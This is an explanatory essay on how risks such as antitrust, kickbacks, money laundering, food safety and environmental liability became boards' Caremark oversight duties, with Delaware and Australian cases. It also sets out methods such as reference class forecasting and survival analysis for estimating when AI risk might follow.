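# How quickly new risks became corporate boards' fiduciary duties, and what the record suggests for AI

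## What is a board's duty to oversee risk?

Shareholders elect a corporation's board of directors to run the business or, in any sizable company, to supervise the managers who run it. Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act on their behalf with care and loyalty. It includes an oversight duty, which requires directors to try in good faith to have some system that brings serious risks to their attention, and to respond when it does. American lawyers often call this the Caremark duty, after the 1996 case that set it out.

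The risks considered serious enough for a board to oversee have changed over the decades. Plant managers once handled pollution, and technicians handled computer security. Environmental liability, the Year 2000 computer bug, data privacy, cybersecurity and climate disclosure each became more of a board responsibility, at very different speeds, and artificial intelligence has started to do the same. Judging how far each risk moved in that direction requires some knowledge of a board's legal duties. In the United States, those duties come mostly from the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, and judges rather than legislators developed most of them.

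### Care, loyalty and the right to sue

Under the duty of care, directors should inform themselves and think before they act, but a Delaware court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. A director breaches the duty of loyalty by putting private interests ahead of the company's or by acting in bad faith.

Courts rarely find a breach of the duty of care because of the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors who made a decision had informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A shareholder cannot overcome this presumption just by showing that the decision was bad. William Allen, then chancellor, or chief judge, of Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, the Court of Chancery, explained this in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). He wrote that a judge might think a decision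 wrong in degrees "extending through 'stupid' to 'egregious' or 'irrational'" and still have no ground to hold the directors liable, so long as their process was rational or carried out in good faith.

Many companies also protect directors through their charters. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a clause that excuses directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a clause, a shareholder who can prove only carelessness, even gross carelessness, gets no damages from the directors.

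When a board's neglect costs a company money, the injured party is the company, and the power to sue on its behalf belongs to the board, whose members may be at fault. A shareholder can get around this by bringing a derivative suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its own directors or officers, to recover the loss for the corporation. Because such a suit takes the decision to sue away from the board, the shareholder must first ask the board to sue (lawyers call the request a "demand") or show that asking would be futile. Under the test for futility that Justice Randy Holland set out in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the complaint must give specific facts that create a reasonable doubt whether the board could have considered the request impartially. The Delaware Supreme Court reworded the test in 2021 but kept its core.

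In oversight cases, shareholders usually sue without first asking the board to do so. They argue that the request would have been futile because most of the directors would be deciding whether to sue themselves. To prevent every shareholder from using this argument, the law requires that the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. So before any witness testifies, the judge must decide whether the facts in the complaint, if true, point to the kind of misconduct for which directors would personally have to pay. Most of the law of oversight consists of rulings at this early stage, and a "win" for the shareholder normally means only that the case can continue. Shareholders therefore need inside facts before they can compel testimony. Their main tool for getting them is Section 220 of the same statute, which lets them inspect a company's books and records, including board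 minutes.

### From Allis-Chalmers to Blue Bell

Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and employed more than 31,000 people at 24 plants and 145 sales offices. From 1956, some employees conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies, and the company pleaded guilty to eight federal antitrust indictments. Its shareholders sued the directors. They found no evidence that any director had known, so they argued that the board should have had a system of watchfulness that would have caught the conspiracy in time. Their strongest evidence was a pair of 1937 consent decrees in which the Federal Trade Commission had barred Allis-Chalmers and nine others from agreeing on uniform prices for condensers and turbine generators. Three directors knew of the decrees, but they had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the decrees forbade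 and had consented only to avoid the expense of contesting them.

The Delaware Supreme Court sided with the directors. Justice Daniel Wolcott (1963), in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co*, reasoned that directors may rely on the honesty of their subordinates, and have no duty to "install and operate a corporate system of espionage", until something happens to make them suspicious. If they then ignore danger signs, liability may well follow. The Allis-Chalmers board had not ignored them. It first heard of the matter from newspaper stories in the summer of 1959, the company's lawyers investigated once a grand jury began to subpoena employees that November, and by February 1960 the board had ordered a new antitrust policy. The part of the modern duty that requires directors to respond to warnings was therefore already law in 1963. The part that requires them to set up a system for detecting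 problems was not, so a board could avoid liability by arranging to hear nothing.

A Delaware judge revisited the point 33 years later, in a case that hardly required him to. Caremark International provided infusion therapy and other care outside hospitals, and government insurance programmes paid for much of it. Federal law forbade the company to pay doctors for referring patients covered by those programmes. Caremark did pay doctors for consulting and research, and prosecutors charged that more than $1.1 million had gone to one Minneapolis physician to induce him to distribute a growth hormone drug. The company eventually pleaded guilty to one felony count of mail fraud, and its fines and reimbursements came to about $250 million.

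Shareholders sued the directors, then agreed to a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. Caremark promised better compliance, including a board committee that would meet at least four times a year, and Allen only had to decide whether this was a fair exchange for dropping the claims. He decided that it was, largely because he thought the claims were "extremely weak". Experts had told the board that the contracts were lawful, though contestable, and the company already had an internal audit plan, an ethics manual and a hotline for reporting illegal conduct.

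But Allen also read *Graham* narrowly. He thought a board in 1996 could no longer do its job without assuring itself that the company had a reporting system designed well enough to bring it the right information in time. He gave three reasons. First, the Delaware Supreme Court had recently stressed, especially in takeover cases, how seriously it regarded the board's role. Second, no board can supervise without information. Third, in 1991 the United States Sentencing Commission had adopted guidelines that sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime and offered reductions to companies with programmes for detecting it. Allen wrote that "any rational person" trying in good faith to govern a company would have to take that into account. So within five years, a change in federal criminal policy had helped alter one influential judge's view of what Delaware directors owed shareholders.

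The opinion was weak precedent. Both sides wanted the settlement, so nobody argued against it, and Allen was predicting what a higher court would say. He wrote that failure to have a system might make a director liable "in theory at least". The higher court agreed ten years later.

It did so in *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about AmSouth, an Alabama bank with some 600 branches. Two swindlers had persuaded employees at a Tennessee branch to open custodial accounts for the victims of a Ponzi scheme, and AmSouth failed to file in time the reports of suspicious activity that the federal Bank Secrecy Act requires. In 2004 the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties, and the Treasury's financial crimes unit found that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won the case, because the bank had a system for overseeing compliance, even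 though that system had failed. Holland wrote that the shareholders were trying to equate "a bad outcome with bad faith". A report by the accounting firm KPMG, which AmSouth had hired under a regulator's order, described a compliance department of nineteen professionals, yearly presentations to the board and quarterly reviews by a board committee.

Two parts of that opinion have lasted. The first is its definition of a breach. Directors are in breach if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so cut themselves off from news of problems. The second type of breach includes cases about ignored red flags. For either type, the shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The court regards that as worse than gross negligence, and different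 in kind.

Second, Holland moved oversight from the duty of care to the duty of loyalty, where a charter clause cannot eliminate damages. Allen had described oversight as a matter of care, which would have let companies eliminate those damages through their charters. He had noted a 1995 ruling that dismissed a similar claim against the directors of Baxter, Caremark's former parent, partly because Baxter had such a clause. The drawback for shareholders is that a loyalty claim requires bad faith, so they cannot win by showing that directors were merely lazy or out of their depth.

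Thirteen years later, a case about Blue Bell Creameries made clearer what counts as an utter failure. The Texas company makes little besides ice cream. From 2009 federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems in its plants, such as condensation dripping into open cartons. Tests found listeria, a bacterium that can kill, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Managers saw the results but, according to the complaint, the board did not. The minutes supported this, as their only mention of food safety in 2014 was a remark that a recent sanitation audit "went well". In early 2015 eight people fell ill after eating Blue Bell's products and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, shut its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. During the crisis the board passed a resolution supporting the chief executive.

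The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and an outside laboratory, government inspectors came regularly, and managers briefed the board on operations, so the court reasoned that a system existed and the shareholder was only complaining about its quality. That was roughly the logic of *Stone*. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill* because all of these measures operated at the level of management. The board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to pass safety reports up to it. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019) wrote that directors have wide freedom to design a system, but they must try to create one that operates at the level of the board. For an ice cream maker, food safety was "essential and mission critical". A mission-critical risk now means one so central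 to a company's business that courts expect the board itself to monitor it, and the Court of Chancery soon applied the idea to aircraft safety at Boeing.

*Marchand* also shows how the demand rule works. The shareholder had a separate claim against two executives, and to pursue it he had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors who held eight of the board's fifteen votes. The lower court counted seven, but Strine added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had spent 28 years at Blue Bell. The chief executive's family had led a fundraising campaign that got a college building named after Rankin.

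*Marchand* uses the legal test from *Stone* almost word for word, but the court looked in a different place for evidence. Strine read the board's own minutes and was willing to infer bad faith from how little was in them. The ruling gave the shareholder only the right to gather evidence, though.

### Breaking the law and losing a bet

All four of those companies had broken laws or failed safety inspections, whereas Citigroup had lost money. By late 2007 the bank had about $55 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit, and in January 2008 it announced a write-down of $18.1 billion for a single quarter. Its shareholders brought what they called a Caremark claim, alleging that the directors had ignored red flags for more than two years. The red flags they cited included a newspaper column by the economist Paul Krugman about a housing bubble,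 the bankruptcy of a subprime lender and a series of downgrades by the rating agencies.

Chancellor William Chandler dismissed the oversight claims in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009) and let through only a claim about the departing chief executive's pay package. Most of the supposed red flags were public signs of a worsening market, and Chandler saw the suit as an attempt to make directors pay for business decisions that had turned out badly. He argued that companies, and banks above all, earn their returns by taking risks, and that a small chance of a huge loss sometimes comes up even when the people who accepted it judged it correctly. A court looking back after a loss can hardly tell bad luck from bad judgment. If directors had to pay whenever a court decided against them, they would, in his view, stop taking the risks that shareholders want.

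Lawbreaking gets no such protection. The examples of bad faith that Holland had quoted from an earlier case about Disney include an intent to violate "positive law". Positive law here means the statutes and regulations that bind the company itself, as opposed to good practice or business prudence. A board may therefore decide to hold more mortgages, but it may not decide to launder money, even if doing so would be profitable.

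Chandler allowed that some set of facts might support a claim about business risk. Gentile and Christensen (2009), of the law firm that had represented Citigroup's directors, read him as the first Delaware judge to acknowledge a duty to oversee business risk, and also as having made it extraordinarily difficult for anyone to win a claim based on that duty. Their firm's work for the directors gave them a reason to favor that reading. But another Delaware firm, Potter Anderson, took a similar view in *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* (2009), which says that without bad faith, directors are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. Business-risk claims fail at the stage of proof, even though the duty itself is defined more broadly. Allen wanted reports on business performance as well as on compliance, and Strine spoke of monitoring a company's operations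 and finances too.

Delaware courts keep no list of the risks that boards must oversee. A judge considers a new risk only after something has gone wrong and a shareholder has sued. The shareholder must then plead bad faith, which is far easier if the board disregarded one of the company's legal obligations. *Graham* involved antitrust law, *Caremark* a ban on kickbacks, *Stone* the Bank Secrecy Act and *Marchand* food safety regulation. *Citigroup* involved no such obligation, and the oversight claims failed. So a new risk usually becomes part of the board's duty once a statute or regulation covers it. This is an inference from a handful of cases, not a rule that any of the judges stated, and a later ruling on the hack of the software company SolarWinds casts some doubt on it. Breaking the law is also not enough by itself to make directors liable. The directors of Allis-Chalmers, in *Graham*,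 and AmSouth, in *Stone*, were not held liable even though their companies had broken the law.

A duty to oversee a risk does not mean that directors will have to pay damages if they oversee it poorly. No judge ordered a director to do so in these five cases. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. He thought this difficulty was healthy because capable people would otherwise refuse to serve on boards, and he expected the duty to keep prompting directors to do their work anyway. A court can therefore recognize that the duty covers a risk and rule for the directors in the same opinion, as happened with money laundering in *Stone*. Surviving a motion to dismiss, as the claim in *Marchand* did, is a separate and usually harder step than establishing that the duty covers a risk.

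### Where carelessness is enough

Australian and British law do not require bad faith. Under section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, the test is whether a director or officer used the care and diligence of a reasonable person in the same office and circumstances, according to the catchwords reproduced in Dundas Lawyers' *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Liability Judgment) [2026] FCA 196* (2026). Section 174 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 sets a similar test. In Australia, the corporate regulator, ASIC, can also bring the case itself and ask for fines and disqualification, so nobody has to persuade the board to sue.

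The Star Entertainment case shows the difference this makes. Star ran casinos. Its largest junket, an operator that brings in wealthy gamblers, was Suncity, which accounted for about A$5.9 billion of turnover in the 2019 financial year. Star kept dealing with Suncity despite reports of criminal links. It also let customers get gambling money with China UnionPay debit cards, which UnionPay prohibited, and misled its own bank about the practice. In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and officers, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

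Four of the eleven ended up liable, all of them executives. Harry Theodore, the finance chief, and Gregory Hawkins, the chief casino officer, admitted breaches before trial. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, had breached his duties in four of the seven instances ASIC pleaded, and that Paula Martin, the general counsel, had breached hers in all three (Hanrahan 2026, *ASIC and The Star*). Lee dismissed the case against the seven non-executive directors. ASIC will not appeal, according to an editor's note to its *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). In June the court fined Bekier A$700,000 and Martin A$400,000, and disqualified them from managing companies for six and seven years respectively (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues 2026, *ASIC v Bekier*).

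Bekier, the managing director, also sat on the board, so one board member did lose, but over his conduct as an executive. Among other failures, he did not properly deal with a KPMG report on weaknesses in Star's money-laundering controls. In the AmSouth case, the directors had escaped liability because of a KPMG report on the same subject. ASIC had to prove only that a reasonable person in Bekier's or Martin's job would have done better, not that either of them knew they were failing in their duties.

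For Star's outside directors, the gap between Australian and Delaware law was smaller than the statutes suggest. LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers, reported that they narrowly escaped liability and that the judge sharply criticized them for asking too few questions. But it concluded that a board may rely on its managers until obvious red flags call for harder questions, which is close to what Wolcott wrote in 1963. In principle, Australia's reasonable-person test could cover a new risk sooner than Delaware's test does, because it could apply as soon as a sensible director would ask about the risk, even if no statute covered it. The Star case did not test that idea, because Australian casinos were already subject to money-laundering laws.

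## How can the delay from management concern to board duty be measured?

Companies usually manage a new risk for years before anyone expects their directors to oversee it. If past delays followed a pattern, they could help forecast the delay for AI. But measuring a delay requires a start date and an end date, and people can reasonably disagree about both, sometimes by decades.

### Forecasting from past cases

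In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided a forecaster's evidence into two kinds. Case data describe the particular case, such as a novel's plot and author, while base-rate data describe how similar cases turned out, such as the usual sales of novels. People rely on case data even when those data are scant. One result is the planning fallacy, their term for the habit of underestimating how long projects will take. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but there is a good chance of at least one. Kahneman and Tversky advised asking "how long do such projects usually last?" instead of trying to foresee the particular mishap. Forecasters now call this approach the outside view.

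Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. The team's curriculum expert, when then asked about comparable teams, recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

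Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner picks a set of similar past cases, the reference class, that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. The planner then works out how the results of those cases were distributed and places the new project within that distribution. In August 2004 Britain's Department for Transport began requiring this procedure of local authorities seeking money for transport schemes. In a class of 172 completed road projects, 80% had overrun their budgets by no more than 32%, so a planner accepting a one-in-five risk of overspending had to add 32% to the estimate. That October, consultants applied the rail figures to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoter had estimated a cost of about £320 million, including a reserve, but the past projects implied £400 million for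 the same one-in-five risk of overspending.

The details of a case can still justify moving a forecast away from the average of past cases, but how far depends on the forecaster's skill. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000. If the editor can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, Kahneman and Tversky would score that skill at 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus one) and move the forecast to 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. An editor with no such skill should forecast 4,000. Few people, if any, have a track record of predicting when a risk will become a board duty, so there is little basis for moving far from the average of past cases.

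When estimating this delay, reading too much into one dramatic lawsuit is a more likely mistake than optimism. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasters, recommends starting from past cases to avoid a similar mistake. Optimism is less of a worry here than in construction, because nobody has promised to make AI a board duty by a certain date.

The method has a mixed record, though most of the 61 articles reviewed in *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) are favorable. It improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, for instance, but not for a Danish project worth billions of kroner. In one study, it beat rival methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. No fusion power plants exist yet, so researchers proposed using a reference class of other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Flyvbjerg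 concedes that choosing a class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the past may not include the most extreme outcomes.

Five risks are too small a sample to give precise odds. Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) reserves the term "reference class" for larger samples with closer similarities, and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, comparing AI with pollution and the Year 2000 bug is an analogy, though it may still be worth making. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and energy, and concluded that such comparisons can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially.

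### Seven milestones

Comparing risks requires the same definitions each time. These seven run from the first sign of organized concern to the first claim that gets past a judge:

| Milestone | What counts | How to date it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Management concern | Several large companies, or a body speaking for them, manage the risk | First year for which records show this; one company's memo or one scientist's warning is not enough |
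| 2. Binding law | A statute or rule imposes duties about the risk on a broad class of companies | Year of enactment or final adoption, even if the duties start later |
| 3. Board named | A rule, official guidance or settlement makes the board itself responsible | Year of publication, or of the settlement |
| 4. Common practice | Most large companies exposed to the risk assign it to the board or a board committee | First year in which a survey or a count of company documents shows a majority |
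| 5. First suit | A derivative suit accuses directors of failing to oversee the risk | Year of filing |
| 6. Judicial recognition | A court opinion says that the oversight duty can reach the risk, even if the directors win | Year of the opinion; a dismissal that does not address the point does not count |
| 7. Surviving claim | A court refuses to dismiss an oversight claim about the risk at the outset | Year of the ruling, or of the appeal ruling if a higher court revives the claim |

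The milestones are numbered for reference and can occur in a different order. The last three nearly always come in sequence, because a court normally rules only after someone has sued, and a claim that survives implies that the duty covers the risk. A single ruling can meet both of the last two. The other four can come at almost any point. A regulator may order a company to set up a board committee years before any shareholder sues, and shareholders may sue over a risk that no statute covers, as Citigroup's did over its losses on subprime mortgages. The Australian regulator's case against Star's directors would not count as a first suit, because no shareholder brought it on the company's behalf.

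### Three meanings of a recognized duty

A regulator considers a duty to exist once an official document assigns the risk to the board (milestone 3). This can happen early, because an agency can act before there is an accident or a plaintiff. But guidance may not be binding, a settlement binds only the companies that sign it, and a bank supervisor's rule does not apply to other industries.

A board adviser would look at what most boards do (milestone 4). This is the closest of the three to directors' actual behavior, but a company can add a risk to a committee's written duties and the committee may never discuss it.

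Court rulings provide the dates for two milestones, judicial recognition (milestone 6) and a surviving claim (milestone 7). *Stone v. Ritter* showed that the first can occur without the second. Both depend on chance, because a company has to suffer a loss and the parties must not settle before the judge rules. If companies manage a risk well, a court may never mention it.

The choice of endpoint can change the measured delay from a few years to several decades. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906, and in 2019 Delaware's highest court called food safety "mission critical" for an ice cream maker. That 113-year gap does not mean that food companies' directors could ignore contamination until the ruling.

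Philosophers face a related difficulty called the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and each may give it a different probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because a forecaster can choose the method that works for the cases of interest. The same reasoning applies to deciding when the delay ends. A director worried about being sued needs the courts' dates, whereas someone who wants to know when boards will start watching AI systems should look at common practice.

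### An invented example

Suppose that a packaging film called Corvane sheds a dust that damages workers' lungs. The film, the events and the dates are all invented.

| Year | Invented event | Milestone | Years since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | A trade association publishes handling rules for its members | Management concern | 0 |
| 1994 | A safety agency settles with one manufacturer, which must form a board committee on dust | Board named | 4 |
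| 1997 | Another manufacturer's shareholders sue its directors, then settle | First suit | 7 |
| 2001 | Congress passes a law for every factory that uses the film | Binding law | 11 |
| 2008 | A survey finds for the first time that most large users assign dust to a board committee | Common practice | 18 |
| 2013 | A judge writes that the oversight duty covers dust, but dismisses the suit | Judicial recognition | 23 |
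| 2021 | A different judge lets a claim proceed | Surviving claim | 31 |

Dust became a board duty in 4 years under the regulator's definition, 18 under the practitioner's, and 23 or 31 under the court's, depending on which of the two rulings is counted.

The measured delay also depends on the start date. Suppose one company's doctor had warned its managers about the dust in a 1986 memo. The dating rule excludes that memo, but a historian might well start there. Every delay would then be four years longer, which would double the delay until the regulator acted but lengthen the longest delay by only about an eighth. A lawyer might prefer to start from the 2001 statute. The courts would then have taken 12 or 20 years, and the regulator would have acted seven years before the start date.

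### Unfinished cases

Anyone who studied Corvane in 2015 would have found no surviving claim and learned only that this milestone takes more than 25 years. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that observation ended before it reached the milestone, so it gives only a minimum duration. Leaving out censored cases makes the typical delay look too short, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

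Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. They usually use the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Dudley, Wickham and Coombs explain in *An Introduction to Survival Statistics* (2016). Researchers count each patient for as long as they observed them, and recalculate the share of survivors whenever someone dies. For board duties, the event they would count is reaching the milestone instead of death.

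Of five more invented risks, three won judicial recognition after 6, 10 and 22 years, and the other two were still unrecognized when observation ended, after 14 and 30 years. At year 6, one of the five risks is recognized, which leaves 80% unrecognized. At year 10, one of the remaining four is recognized, and the unrecognized share falls to three quarters of 80%, or 60%. The risk last observed at year 14 then leaves the count without changing the share. At year 22, one of the two risks still under observation is recognized, which halves the share to 30%. The median delay is the point at which the unrecognized share first falls to half or less, so here it is 22 years. Discarding the two unrecognized cases would have given a median of 10 years, and counting them as recognized when observation ended would have given 14.

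With so few cases, a single outcome can change the median substantially. If the risk last observed at year 14 had been recognized a year later, the median would have been 15 years, not 22. Dudley and colleagues relay advice to stop the curve in a small study once fewer than ten patients remain, and this sample starts with only five risks. *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* adds that the standard formula understates the uncertainty in small samples. For a handful of risks, the technique is useful mainly because it keeps unfinished cases in the analysis.

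It also assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as the others still under observation. Once the date had passed, the Year 2000 problem was much less likely than other open cases to become a board duty. A single median cannot show both how many risks never become duties and how long the others take. The curriculum expert avoided this problem by giving two figures, the share of teams that gave up and the time the rest needed.

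AI is still an unfinished case. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar point about arms control, comparing the time past treaties took with the time available to govern AI. It cautions that the time available for AI is a conjecture, whereas the treaty times were observed.

### Late dates, hindsight and borrowed law

Records tend to date events later than they happened. Dudley and colleagues describe a breast cancer trial in which doctors scanned patients every nine weeks and dated a tumor's growth from the scan that revealed it, although the growth had probably begun between scans. Surveys of boards are much less frequent, so the first one to show a majority may appear years after the majority formed, which makes the delay look longer. If the earliest evidence of management concern has disappeared from the archives, the start date is late too, which makes the delay look shorter.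 The two errors partly cancel, but by an unknown amount.

Hindsight bias is harder to correct. People remember environmental liability and cybersecurity as board matters because both became prominent, while risks that stayed with managers left no famous rulings. Kahneman and Tversky warned that experts tend to recall surprises and memorable cases. Cantarelli and colleagues describe correcting for this by gathering a large pool of cases first and then selecting from it by fixed criteria. The five risks did not come from such a pool. Comparing them with risks that never reached the board can show how much the selection matters, but it cannot remove the bias.

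A Kaplan-Meier estimate also assumes that risks that emerged early and late were equally likely to become board duties after a given delay, which was not true here. Companies were managing pollution long before *Caremark* set out the modern oversight duty in 1996, so for years courts had no such duty to extend. By the time shareholders sued over large data breaches, the duty existed and their lawyers only had to argue that it applied. A shorter delay for a recent risk may therefore reflect law that judges had already developed for older ones. Medical researchers can check for this by splitting their patients into early and late groups, but five risks are too few to split this way, since one group would have two cases and the other three.

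## How did environmental liability become a board matter?

Environmental liability is the money a company owes for pollution, including cleanup costs, fines and damages. Federal regulators brought it to boards' attention about eight years after the earliest good records of large companies managing it. Courts took 49 years to let a shareholder's oversight claim about it go ahead.

| Milestone | Date | What happened | Years after 1971 |
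|---|---|---|---|
| Management concern | 1971 at the latest | U.S. Steel and Exxon were estimating pollution costs or paying them | 0 |
| Binding law | 1970 | Congress passed the Clean Air Act | −1 |
| Board named | 1979 | U.S. Steel's settlement with a federal regulator gave its board specific tasks | 8 |
| Common practice | Probably the 1990s | Large companies set up board environmental committees; the year is an estimate | About 20 to 30 |
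| First suit | About 1977 | Allied Chemical's directors faced a derivative suit over pesticide pollution | About 6 |
| Judicial recognition | 1996 | The *Caremark* opinion named environmental law | 25 |
| Surviving claim | 2020 | A claim over a Plains All American oil spill went ahead | 49 |

### Pollution as a financial disclosure

An 1899 statute banned dumping refuse in navigable waters without a permit, but Congress was mainly concerned with shipping. The Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act of 1972 regulated pollution across American industry. The first good evidence that companies were managing the cost comes from the same years. *Environmental Disclosure Rules* (1979) describes a federal finding that U.S. Steel's officers and directors knew of its environmental problems and their possible consequences by 1971. The company also repeatedly estimated what regulation would cost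 it. Exxon counted its spending on environmental research and pollution prevention from 1970. Steel mills and refineries must have dealt with complaints about smoke long before then, so delays measured from 1971 are minimums.

In June 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, to make companies report their effects on the environment. In July the SEC told companies only to disclose when complying with environmental law might require large capital spending or materially change their earnings. In a 1973 release, it told them to also disclose when compliance might materially affect their competitive position. The release also required companies to report any environmental proceeding brought by a government, however small, but a private suit only if it claimed more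 than 10% of the company's current assets.

The environmental group wanted facts about the pollution itself. It won twice in a federal trial court, but an appeals court sided with the SEC in April 1979. The SEC argued that securities law entitled investors only to economic information. So pollution became a board matter through the company's accounts, as a possible cost that the company might be hiding from its shareholders.

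Enforcement had begun by then. In March 1977 the SEC (1977) accused Allied Chemical of failing to disclose its financial exposure from discharging toxic chemicals, including the pesticide ingredient Kepone. Allied settled without admitting or denying the accusation, and agreed to investigate its environmental risks and disclose the material ones. The SEC's announcement did not assign that work to the board.

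The SEC's 1979 settlement with U.S. Steel gave the company's board specific duties over environmental disclosure. The SEC concluded that the company had an active policy of resisting environmental rules it thought unreasonable and delaying the spending they required, and that its reports from 1973 to 1977 had left out much of the likely cost. The SEC (1979) called this its first enforcement action under its environmental disclosure rules. U.S. Steel agreed to hire a consultant to estimate the full cost of compliance, and to appoint a task force that would report to the board's audit committee. According to *Environmental Disclosure Rules*, the cost study also went to the full board, which had to review the company's past disclosures and set up procedures for better ones.

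Occidental Petroleum's settlement in July 1980 went further. Its subsidiary Hooker Chemical had dumped chemicals in an abandoned canal project in Niagara Falls, New York, in the 1940s. Houses were later built on the covered site, called Love Canal, and in the 1970s chemicals began seeping into basements and yards, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) recounts. Luella Kenny, a cancer research assistant who had lived about a tenth of a mile away, wrote in her *Statement to the Annual Meeting of Occidental Petroleum Share Holders* (1980) that her family had abandoned its home because of the toxins. She prepared the statement in support of a resolution on corporate responsibility.

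Six weeks later the SEC (1980) announced that Occidental, without admitting or denying the findings, had designated a director to prepare an environmental report. The director had to be acceptable to the SEC and had to make sure the board knew of the company's potential environmental liabilities. The settlement also covered signed but undated letters of resignation, which Armand Hammer, the chairman, had requested from some board nominees, according to Quimbee's *In the Matter of Occidental Petroleum Corp*, a summary for law students. A director who had signed one would have had good reason not to press Hammer about chemical waste.

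1980 is a better date than 1979 for the "board named" milestone if it requires a board member to answer for the liabilities themselves, not just for how the company reports them. But these settlements bound only two companies, and they still let a board pollute as much as the law allowed if the company disclosed the possible cost to investors.

### Paying for old waste

In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund). It holds four groups liable: a site's current owner or operator, whoever owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, whoever arranged for the disposal, and whoever accepted the waste for transport. Liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it was not careless. It is also joint and several, so one company may have to pay the whole bill for a site that many used. Dugan (1993) explains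 in *Liabilities of Corporate Individuals for Environmental Claims Under CERCLA* that liability is retroactive, so it reaches waste dumped decades before the law existed.

A company that had obeyed every rule of the 1950s could therefore owe millions in the 1980s. *Liability of Corporate Officers Under CERCLA* (1990) reports estimates of the national cleanup bill as high as $500 billion, or about $2,000 per American. A site's current owner was liable too, so a company could also become liable by buying contaminated land. Careful conduct from then on could not remove these liabilities, so companies had to find out what they had already done and what they were about to buy.

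CERCLA did not say whether directors and officers had to pay as well. Most courts applied the ordinary rule that people who run a corporation are not liable for its wrongs merely because of their position, but are liable for wrongs they take part in. One early case involved NEPACCO, a Missouri disinfectant maker whose process produced dioxin. Its vice-president, John Lee, had approved a plan to dump drums of waste on a nearby farm. A federal appeals court held Lee personally liable under CERCLA for arranging the disposal, but overturned a finding that the president was liable merely because he had the power to control it.

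Limited involvement in a site worked as a defense. In another case, a chairman who owned 85% of the company visited the plant one to three times a year and read the financial statements. An appeals court agreed that this was too little to make the chairman an "operator" of the site.

A few judges disliked the incentive created by a rule based only on direct involvement. In a case about Arco Industries, a federal trial court thought such a rule encouraged senior people "not to see" what happened at their plants. *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* had left the same weakness in Delaware law. The Arco court proposed to ask instead whether a person in a closely held company could have prevented the discharge or greatly reduced it. But the parties settled before the court applied its test, and Dugan wrote in 1993 that the test had not become the prevailing view. Most cases in which individuals had to pay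 concerned small companies whose owners ran them day to day. An outside director of a large public company faced little personal risk under CERCLA.

The remaining option was the derivative suit. In *CERCLA Derivative Suits*, Fontana (2000) argued that shareholders should use such suits to make directors repay what their companies lost under CERCLA. Fontana was still presenting this largely as a proposal twenty years after the statute passed.

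### What Exxon promised

On March 24, 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon lost about $3.4 billion, according to a court's tally reported in Crusto's *Green Business*.

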